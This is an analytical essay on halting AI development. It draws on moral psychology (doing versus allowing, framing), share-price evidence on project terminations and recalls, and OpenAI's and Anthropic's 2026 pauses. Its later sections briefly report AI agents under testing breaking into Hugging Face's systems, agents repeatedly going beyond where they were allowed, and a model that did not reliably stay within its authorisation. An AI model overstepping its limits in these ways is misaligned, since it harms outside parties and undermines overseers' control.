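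Researchers have found similar attitudes in other countries. For *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets* (1991), Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov telephoned people in Moscow and New York. About two-thirds in each city thought it unfair for flower sellers to raise prices on a holiday. Supreet Kaur's *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets* (2019) includes a survey of farm labourers and employers in India, who generally thought pay cuts unfair but were much more tolerant of inflation that had the same effect. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) describes a laboratory market in which buyers who were used to high prices were more likely to accept a high price as fair.

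*Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* tests whether people are more willing to be selfish with money if they can do it by remaining passive. Remaining passive usually takes less effort than acting, and may just mean that someone wasn't paying attention. When the experimenters removed these differences, they found no evidence that people preferred to be selfish passively. They studied people's own choices, not their judgements of others, but the result suggests that whether someone acts or remains passive may sometimes seem to matter only because of other differences that usually go with it.

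### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that wording can change a choice comes from a problem devised by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain outcome.

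The two groups had the same options, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. Kahneman and Tversky argued that the word "saved" makes people start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, and people prefer a certain gain to a gamble. The word "die" makes them start from everyone being alive and see each death as a loss, and they will take a risk to avoid a certain loss.

The result has held up fairly well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people, and found an effect a little over half the original size. But people may not be quite as irrational as this suggests. David Mandel's *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make that programme better than one under which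 400 die. The effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". However, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found an effect in 2016 after removing this ambiguity, so how people read the numbers probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Are the rescue cases a framing effect?

Tamara Horowitz used this research against Quinn in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998). In Rescue I, the one man will die unless the rescuers come, so we may treat his death as the reference point and see saving him as a gain. In Rescue II, he is safe until they drive over him, so his death seems a loss. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory says that people dislike a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. We would therefore object more to Rescue II even if we had never thought about doing and allowing. Horowitz concludes that our judgements about these cases don't support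 the doctrine of doing and allowing.

If she is right, the simple argument for halting loses much of its support, since people accept the doctrine largely because of cases like these. A philosopher who says that killing is harder to justify than letting die might only be expressing in moral terms the same reaction that made Canadians object more to a pay cut than to a cancelled bonus.

People's dislike of losses may not be strong enough to explain our judgements in the way Horowitz proposes. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles that a gain of *x* dollars has a value of about *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars a value of about −2.25*x*^0.88. If we counted lives in the same way, saving five people would be worth about 4.1 and killing one about −2.25. The rescuers would have less reason to drive on in Rescue II than in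 Rescue I, but on balance they still should, whereas Foot and Quinn say they must stop. People may well dislike killing someone far more than these figures imply, but Horowitz's defenders would then have to explain why without using the distinction between killing and letting die. The dissertation *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* also argues that prospect theory has not been shown to explain moral decisions better.

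*Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (Kamm, 1998) examines whether findings of this kind bear on the questions philosophers ask. The *Encyclopedia* reports a related case from Kamm's later work. A driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom because a plague of poisonous snakes will reach their town in a few hours. Another person is blocking the road, and the five will arrive too late unless she drives over him. All six are healthy now, so death would be a loss to any of them, but it still seems wrong to kill the one.

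Horowitz could answer that we already think of the five as doomed, and so see their survival as a gain. Psychologists could test this by asking people what they take for granted about the five before asking for a verdict. Without such a test the answer isn't very persuasive, because someone can explain almost any verdict by choosing the reference point after hearing it.

Kamm also argues that wording can't change whether an agent does or allows harm, because the correct baseline is normally what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. Camilla Colombo objected in 2018 that we can rely on this baseline only if we have already accepted a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. For a company deciding whether to halt a training run, not intervening means letting the run finish if it would do so unattended, but could mean letting it lapse if it needs daily work.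 We therefore have to decide what counts as intervening before we can use Kamm's baseline to judge whether the company does harm.

Colombo (2024) nevertheless thinks the distinction is useful as a rule of thumb for making moral judgements quickly. She says it usually works but can mislead us when a case is unfamiliar, controversial or missing important details. On her view, we can trust our reaction to a drowning more than our reaction to a board that withholds a finished AI model.

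In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), Mark van Roojen replies that Horowitz misunderstands how we reflect on our first reactions to cases. Once we know what produced a reaction, we can still ask whether that was a good reason for it. A teacher who discovers that she gives lower marks when she is hungry will want to correct them, but she probably won't if she discovers that she gives lower marks to essays without evidence.

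Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem and understands that the programmes are the same can't sensibly keep preferring the certain outcome in one version and the gamble in the other. But Foot described her two rescues side by side, and many readers still judge them differently, because the rescuers do different things to the man. So van Roojen's reply gives us some reason to keep trusting our judgements about the rescues. It doesn't prove them right, since people can reflect carefully and still approve of a bias.

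### When people call conduct "doing"

Even if the distinction matters, people may apply it differently depending on whether they approve of what someone did. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (2008). In one of their stories, a doctor disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator. Some people read that the doctor wanted the man to die with dignity, and others read that he thought the man was wasting his time. The second group was more inclined to say that the doctor ended the man's life, and less inclined to say that he allowed it to end, although he did the same thing in both versions.

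Ethical Psychology, a blog, quotes similar findings about three kinds of end-of-life decision. People said that doctors who followed a patient's wishes allowed the patient's life to end, and that doctors who ignored those wishes ended it. They also tended to see the illness as the cause of death if the patient had agreed to the decision, and the doctor as the cause if the patient had not. People might similarly say that a company that halted a project allowed its investors' loss, rather than caused it, if it had warned them before they bought. But if approval affects these judgements, Bronner's view that a doctor can withdraw treatment without killing the patient may seem plausible partly because most of us approve of what such doctors do.

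This research creates another version of the circularity objection to Woollard and McMahan. Someone who thinks a halt reckless will tend to say that the company destroyed Ben's investment, while someone who thinks it responsible will say that the company let the investment lose value. If their moral views of the halt led them to these descriptions, neither can use the description to justify that view. Cushman and his co-authors don't think this is a special problem for the distinction, because moral approval also affects how people judge causes and intentions. That seems fair, but a poll on whether a halt "does harm" would still partly measure how many people approve of it.

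Judgements about causation can also influence moral judgements. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether a person acts or fails to act affects moral judgement mainly by changing how far people see her as the cause of the harm. How people classify an action may matter less to their moral judgement than philosophers assume. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments* that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They infer that people don't base the moral judgement on the classification. If so, persuading the public that a halt only "allows" a loss might not persuade them that the halt is acceptable.

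### Doing, allowing and enabling

Halts are hardest to classify when the company removes something that was holding off a loss. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested how people classify such conduct with four stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In Push, John pushes the cart, and in Stayback, he doesn't put a rock in its way. Both follow Bennett's stories of the same names. In Remove, which resembles Bennett's Kick, John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. In Interpose, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's path.

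In one version of each story, John was blameworthy because he knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have prevented it. In the other, he was innocent because he couldn't have known. In one experiment, 240 Americans recruited online each read one of the eight versions and said whether John did harm or allowed it. In another, a different 240 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

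| Story | "Allowing harm", John blameworthy | "Allowing harm", John innocent | Should compensate, John blameworthy | Should compensate, John innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 17% | 43% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Stayback | 90% | 93% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Interpose | 40% | 60% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Remove | 37% | 80% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

People disagreed most about Interpose and Remove, which fell between the other two. Blame made a large difference in Remove, where the odds of answering "allowing" were about seven times higher if John was innocent. Only 30 people read each version, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22. Blame made no clear difference in Stayback, where nearly everyone said John allowed the harm.

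Barry and colleagues think that removing a barrier belongs in a third category, which they call enabling harm. When they gave another 240 people this option, it was the most popular answer for Interpose and Remove, though for the blameworthy version of Remove it beat "doing harm" by only one person. The answers about compensation also fit this idea. People treated a blameworthy John who removed the rock much like one who pushed the cart, but they treated an innocent John who removed it like one who had only stood by.

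Responses to Push make the third category less convincing. When John was innocent, 53% said he enabled the harm, though he pushed the cart himself and philosophers regard this as a clear case of doing harm. Some people may have chosen "enabling" because it sounded less like an accusation. If so, the experiment doesn't show that they have Barry and colleagues' concept of enabling, in which the agent acts but no complete causal process connects the action to the injury.

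A company that halts a dangerous project doesn't match either version of John. Its directors know that investors will lose money, as the blameworthy John knows about Tom, but they could prevent the loss only by endangering other people. The stories also leave out who owned the rock, although McMahan and Woollard think such facts can decide whether someone does or allows harm. In an experiment more relevant to halts, some participants would read that the rock was John's and others that it was Tom's. Tom would also lose money instead of being injured, since people may be readier to demand compensation for a broken leg than for a fall in a share price.

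### What Ada and Ben might compare

Kahneman and colleagues expected people to disagree most about fairness when several reference points were available. Investors have at least two. If the company pauses its project, anyone who starts from yesterday's price will see the same loss for Ada and Ben. Anyone who starts from the purchase price may say that Ben has lost money but Ada has only missed part of a gain. If the company abandons the project, this disagreement disappears, because $40 is less than either of them paid.

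If investors react as the workers and customers in the surveys did, they will probably object more to a halt when they judge it against a share price that makes it a loss. But shareholders may react differently from the employees, customers and tenants Kahneman and colleagues asked about. A wage normally stays the same until an employer changes it, while a share price moves every day. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people admire someone who sells securities for twice what she paid a month earlier, but would resent a grocer who raised the price of apples in a shortage. So Ben may feel less entitled to yesterday's share price than the photocopying employee felt to her $9 wage.

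People may also care about who gains. When a store auctioned a scarce doll just before Christmas, 74% thought it unfair, but only 21% did if the money would go to UNICEF. A company that abandons a project doesn't gain the $260 that Ben loses, so people might object less than if the directors had issued free shares to their friends, even though the free shares would cost Ben only $150. The comparison isn't exact, because the store's customers never had the doll, while Ben already owned his share.

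The reference point might also affect whether investors want the company to stop. If Ben already thinks of $500 as his, he compares a certain loss of $260 from a pause with a 40% chance of losing $500 from going on. If he starts from nothing, he compares a certain gain of $240 with a 60% chance of gaining $500. The disease problem suggests that he would be more willing to gamble if he already thought of the money as his, though his share and the danger to the public would be the same in both cases.

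A company could take advantage of this when it announces that it is abandoning the project. Fewer shareholders might feel robbed if it told them that they were giving up a 60% chance of $500 than if it told them that each share had lost $260, even though Ben's share would be worth $40 either way.

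## What investors lost when projects were stopped

Ada and Ben each lose $260 when their company abandons its project, because buyers of its shares had expected the project to make a lot of money. If buyers had expected it to lose money, the same decision could have raised the share price. Economists have measured how share prices change when companies end projects, close factories and recall products, and have found that shareholders don't always lose money.

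### Share prices when a company gives up

In 1983 the electronics company Texas Instruments was losing money on home computers. Its shares fell 7% in one day in April after it reported poor sales, and 25% in one day in June after it warned of a $100 million loss. At the end of October it announced further losses and said it was leaving the home computer business. On the next trading day its shares rose 22%, from $101.75 to $124.50.

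Statman and Sepe (1989), in *Project Termination Announcements and the Market Value of the Firm*, attribute the rise in share price to managers' tendency to keep spending on failing projects they are responsible for, in the hope of breaking even. Shareholders can see this but can't easily stop it, so they pay less for the shares. If they expect managers to waste another $2 million before giving up, news that the project is ending adds $2 million to the company's value.

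To test this explanation, Statman and Sepe looked for US companies that had made large losses on operations they discontinued between 1969 and 1983. They left out operations that a company had sold and announcements that came with other news, as Texas Instruments' did, which left 70 cases. For each, they compared the change in the company's share price with the change in the whole stock market over the two days when the news came out. If a company's shares rise 3% while the market rises 1%, the other 2% is a rough measure of what the news was worth. Averaging over many companies reduces the effect of unrelated events.

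The shares beat the market by an average of 1.24% over the two days, whereas in earlier two-day periods they had trailed it by an average of 0.14%. The average gain was 4.04% in the 11 cases where the Wall Street Journal had already reported trouble with the project, and 0.72% in the other 59. This supports the explanation, because shareholders who already knew about the trouble learned only that the waste would end.

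The result is less reassuring for any one shareholder, since only 40 of the 70 companies' shares beat the market. The gain was also unsteady. Statman and Sepe's daily figures add up to a loss of about 2.4% against the market over the next ten trading days, which the shares more than recovered over the following 12 weeks.

Other studies found no gain, or a loss. Cox, Kleiman and Mitchell (1993), in *The Stock Market Reaction to Plant Closings*, found no significant change in shareholders' wealth, on average, after 82 permanent closures. Statman and Sepe mention a study by Blackwell, Marr and Spivey in which share prices fell when a company closed its first plant but showed no clear reaction to later closures. US electricity companies cancelled orders for 117 nuclear plants between 1972 and 1990. According to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*,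 share prices fell when companies announced they were abandoning these projects, even though regulators generally treated the costs in investors' favour.

These findings may be compatible. *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions* explains that an unexpected cut in investment should lower a company's value only if the share price already included a gain from that investment. Dropping a project should make no difference if it was expected to earn only what investors could earn elsewhere for the same risk. Texas Instruments shareholders expected home computers to lose money, so they gained when the company dropped them. Shareholders in the electricity companies probably expected the nuclear plants to be worth more than they cost, so they lost money when the projects were stopped.

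Stopping an AI company's most advanced project is likely to be more like abandoning a nuclear plant than dropping a failing home computer, because people pay high prices for shares in these companies mainly in the expectation that future models will be very profitable. But a safety problem could give a company a reason to drop a model that was never going to sell, and its shareholders might be glad.

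### Separating the halt from the bad news

A fall in the share price after a halt can be misleading, because investors usually learn about a problem as well as the decision to stop. The same is true of write-offs. John Elliott and Wayne Shaw studied 240 large write-offs that US companies disclosed between 1982 and 1985, and found that share prices fell on average on the news. Most of the companies had been doing badly for several years, so investors were probably reacting to what they learned about the business from the write-off. Statman and Sepe cite evidence from Strong and Meyer that write-downs often come when outsiders replace a company's senior managers, which suggests that the previous managers had put off admitting the loss.

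Product recalls are more like safety halts. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. It found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, and that competing manufacturers also lost value. Perhaps a recall makes customers doubt the whole industry, or leads investors to expect stricter regulation.

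Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reanalyzed the car recalls after reclassifying some of the data and excluding recalls that came at about the same time as other important news. They found little evidence that recalls caused significant losses for the company or its rivals. So we can't assume that a company's share price will fall whenever it admits a safety problem, though Merck's shareholders lost a great deal when it withdrew Vioxx.

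We can't tell from a fall in share price, even a large one, how much a recall itself cost investors. If a car's brakes are faulty, the company will probably face lawsuits and lose customers whether or not it recalls the car, and a recall may reduce both. Suppose Ben's company announces that its model is dangerous and that it is abandoning the project, and his share falls from $300 to $40. If buyers had learned about the danger but expected the company to carry on, the share might have fallen to $140. The danger would then account for $160 of Ben's loss, and the decision to stop for only $100. In practice nobody sees the $140 price, because the company announces the danger and the decision together.

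### What it is worth to wait

A company that pauses a project keeps the chance to continue it later. Clark's *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option* compares the right to abandon an asset to a financial option that lets its owners sell at a set price without obliging them to. It uses asset sales by 144 British companies between 1985 and 1991 to study whether investors price this right correctly. The right to pause is valuable for a similar reason, since the company may avoid spending money on a project that turns out badly.

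Suppose continuing a project costs $60 a share, and the project is equally likely to bring in $200 a share or cause $100 a share of damage. If the company continues now and has to pay for the damage, the project is worth 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 − $60 = −$10 a share to shareholders, so they would be better off if the company dropped it.

But shareholders have limited liability, so people injured by the company can claim its assets but not the shareholders' savings. If the company can't pay for all the damage, other people bear the rest. In the extreme case where they bear all of it, continuing the project is worth 0.5 × $200 − $60 = $40 to shareholders.

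Now suppose the company can wait until it knows whether the project will succeed. It will spend the $60 only if the answer is yes, so waiting is worth 0.5 × ($200 − $60) = $70, minus the cost of the delay.

| What the company does | Value to shareholders if the company pays for damage | Value to shareholders if others bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on now | −$10 | $40 |
| Drops the project | $0 | $0 |
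| Waits, and delay costs $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Waits, and delay costs $40 | $30 | $30 |

Even if shareholders would never have to pay for the damage, they therefore gain from any pause that costs less than $30, because the company avoids spending $60 on a project that would earn nothing. If the company has to pay for the damage, they gain from any pause that costs less than $70, because their best alternative is to drop the project.

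Competition can reverse this result. If the pause costs $40 instead of $20 because rivals take customers, shareholders who would not have paid for the damage are $10 worse off than if the company had continued. The pause still spares other people a 50% chance of $100 in damage, or $50 on average.

The benefit also depends on how much the company learns. If its tests are right only 80% of the time, it will sometimes drop a good project or continue a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × $200 − 0.5 × $60 = $50 to shareholders who don't pay for damage, so they gain only if the delay costs less than $10. If the company learns nothing from the pause, they lose whatever the delay costs.

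The timing of the pause also matters. If the company has already spent the $60, waiting can't recover that money. For shareholders who don't pay for damage, releasing a finished model now would be worth 0.5 × $200 = $100, and waiting would be worth $100 minus the cost of delay. So they have a financial reason to want safety tests before an expensive training run, but much less reason to want them afterwards, unless the company has to pay for the damage its model causes.

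Some lawsuits try to make AI companies pay for harm they cause. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If suits like this succeed, the effect on investors will be closer to the figures in the table's first column, and more pauses will be in investors' interest.

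### Investors who own a little of everything

The calculation leaves out damage to other people, but many shareholders also own part of the companies that would be damaged. A pension fund may hold shares in nearly every large company. If an AI model caused a catastrophe that shut down banks or power stations, the fund would lose money on its shares in the companies that own them too.

Suppose all listed companies together are worth $100 trillion, and continuing a project would make one AI company worth $40 billion more. It would also create a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys 10% of the value of every listed company, an expected loss of $100 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would gain $400 million from the AI company and have an expected loss of $1 billion from the risk of disaster. The fund should want the company to stop, although someone who owned shares only in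 that company might want it to continue.

Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). She argued that very large investors have a financial reason to press oil companies to cut emissions, even if those companies earn less, because a hotter climate would damage the investors' other holdings.

The argument is weaker if other companies would create the same danger anyway. If one company's halt removed only a fifth of the risk, the fund would save $200 million on average and give up $400 million. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect companies with no special safety arrangements to rush into profitable projects that more cautious companies abandon. Halting might also deprive the fund's other companies of a useful product. So an investor in the whole market has more reason to want a halt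 that rivals join than a halt by one company.

If the halt made a disaster less likely, the pension saver who lost a little under 0.9% of her pension may have been better off overall, because her other savings became slightly safer. The employee with all his savings in company shares had no other savings to benefit in this way. His life would also be safer, as everyone's would, but that wouldn't replace the money he lost.

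### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's investors came close to losing a great deal when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, even though work on the models continued. In Fried and Reiter's account, Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand. It then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. When a senior manager told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission."

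Investors had few good options. Reuters reported that some were taking legal advice about suing the board, but the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, so a suit for neglecting profits would have been hard to win. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned to bring Altman back instead. Microsoft was in a better position because, if OpenAI's staff had joined it, it would have had the people who made the models even if its stake in OpenAI had become worthless.

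Within a few months of Altman's return, investors were buying employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, close to the figure they had discussed before the dismissal. So the crisis doesn't seem to have caused investors a lasting loss, though it put them at risk of a very large one.

### Fried's case against the directors

Fried and Reiter use these events to argue that it is dangerous to let what they call "self-appointed mission guardians" overrule investors. These guardians choose their own successors, have no money at stake and answer to nobody else. Fried and Reiter worry that they will do too much, both harming investors and defeating their own purpose, a combination the paper calls "double trouble". Critics usually worry instead that such guardians will give in to investors.

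The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Unilever then gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, against the directors' wishes.

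The figure for Unilever's losses probably includes much that was unrelated to ice cream. Unilever's costs were rising, and its shares dropped sharply in January 2022 after it tried to buy GSK's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter's point about the mission is stronger, because the directors' decision led fairly directly to the permanent licence.

They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors seem to have dismissed Altman partly because they thought he was careless about safety. He stayed, most of them left, and researchers who cared most about safety eventually started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that he was only judging the results in retrospect, not accusing the directors of being bad people or doing the wrong thing.

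One could reply that OpenAI's investors accepted this risk when they invested. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to loosen its nonprofit's control, points out that the founders gave the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. If the directors honestly believed that Altman was endangering the public, they could hardly have kept him to protect the company's valuation. Fried and Reiter partly accept this, saying that guardians who harm investors but advance their mission may be doing what the arrangement was for.

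Fried and Reiter's case against the 2023 board depends on the claim that it made OpenAI less safe. That may be true, but it is hard to know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. The safety-minded researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. Two companies are a small sample for predicting what guardians will do.

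There is now some evidence that OpenAI's overseers can intervene with less disruption. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had used its power to delay model releases. These delays did not cause anything like the crisis of 2023, when the board dismissed a popular chief executive without warning the company's largest investor. Delaying one model for a while puts much less at risk than such a dismissal.

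### The halts of 2026

In June 2026 a decision made outside Anthropic forced the company to suspend its model Claude Fable 5. The suspension took away a product, much as withdrawing a model does, but an investor who lost money would have to blame whoever imposed it or argue that Anthropic had provoked it. Investors' losses are hard to estimate because Anthropic's shares did not begin trading until November and so had no daily market price in June.

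OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work during the summer. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, and Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the work would restart only once further safeguards were in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

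Most of these decisions delayed or interrupted a training run, so they may have left rented computers idle and postponed income from new models. Investors may have lost something, but the loss would be very difficult to calculate because we would need to know how much later the next models arrived, how many customers went to rivals in the meantime and how much damage the new safeguards prevented. The prevented damage could be large, because OpenAI paused after its agents had repeatedly gone where they should not have.

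Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already paid for most of the work, so waiting could not save that money, and investors lost the chance to earn income from the model that autumn. But customers might not have paid much for a model that did things nobody had authorised, and OpenAI might have had to pay for any serious damage it caused. The income OpenAI had hoped for is therefore a poor measure of what the decision cost its investors.

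These losses are harder to measure at private companies. Statman and Sepe could compare share prices before and after an announcement, but OpenAI's investors learn what their shares are worth mainly when the company raises money, which may happen only once or twice a year. Much besides the company's safety decisions can change between funding rounds.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI's valuation came under pressure in the autumn of 2026, though the halts may not have been the cause. In September the company wanted new investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more. By late October it had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because some investors resisted the higher figure, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

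Rai gives several other reasons for the investors' caution. Technology shares were falling, and people were asking whether companies could earn back what they were spending on data centres. Some investors had already put large sums into AI companies, and others wanted to see what Anthropic's shares sold for before investing. To find the effect of OpenAI's halts, we would at least have to subtract the fall in the value of similar companies, as Statman and Sepe subtract the movement of the market. Even then, a target is only what OpenAI hoped to get, while Statman and Sepe use prices that people paid.

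A sale at $1.25 trillion would still leave existing shareholders with a gain of nearly 50% over their last agreed valuation of $852 billion. The $150 billion cut is a loss only in comparison with a price that investors had refused to pay. On December 1, OpenAI had still not completed the sale and was seeking no more than $20 billion, down from the original $30 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

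OpenAI also postponed listing its shares on a stock exchange until 2027. The delay matters to investors and employees who want to sell, but it is not a halt, because the company can train and release models without being listed. Altman told Fortune in September that a listing would be "ill-advised" while the company still needed time to work on safety, Rai reports.

However, the company was considering delaying its listing before any of the summer's pauses. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reported in June that Altman was unwilling to accept a valuation below $1 trillion, and that advisers were worried about unsteady markets. SpaceX shares had just fallen from a high of $202 to $153 after its listing. Safety may have become another reason to wait, but it can't explain why the company was already leaning towards a delay in June.

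News that OpenAI might delay its IPO hurt some investors at once. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that had agreed to invest about $65 billion in OpenAI, fell 13% in a day, The Decoder reports. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that the news also hurt the banks. SoftBank still owned the same stake in OpenAI, but its shareholders had been counting on a listing to give that stake a clear market price. This loss is the easiest to trace in the episode, and it came from a disagreement over price rather than a safety decision.

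### Who went to court

Investors don't appear to have sued OpenAI or Anthropic over any of the halts of 2026, but that doesn't prove they lost nothing. They may have expected to lose in court, since OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. They may also have agreed with the decisions, or not wanted to damage a company they partly owned.

Most of those who did sue wanted to limit AI development. Hindustan Times reports that a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in the autumn, seeking financial penalties and limits on self-improving AI. California's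 attorney general accused OpenAI of having "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

These cases could cost investors much more than a short pause. Shareholders would indirectly pay for any fine or compensation. If a court bans a project, shareholders lose the income from it and the company can no longer decide when to restart it. A board that pauses a project in time may prevent both the payments and the ban, though its investors will probably never know how much money this saved them.
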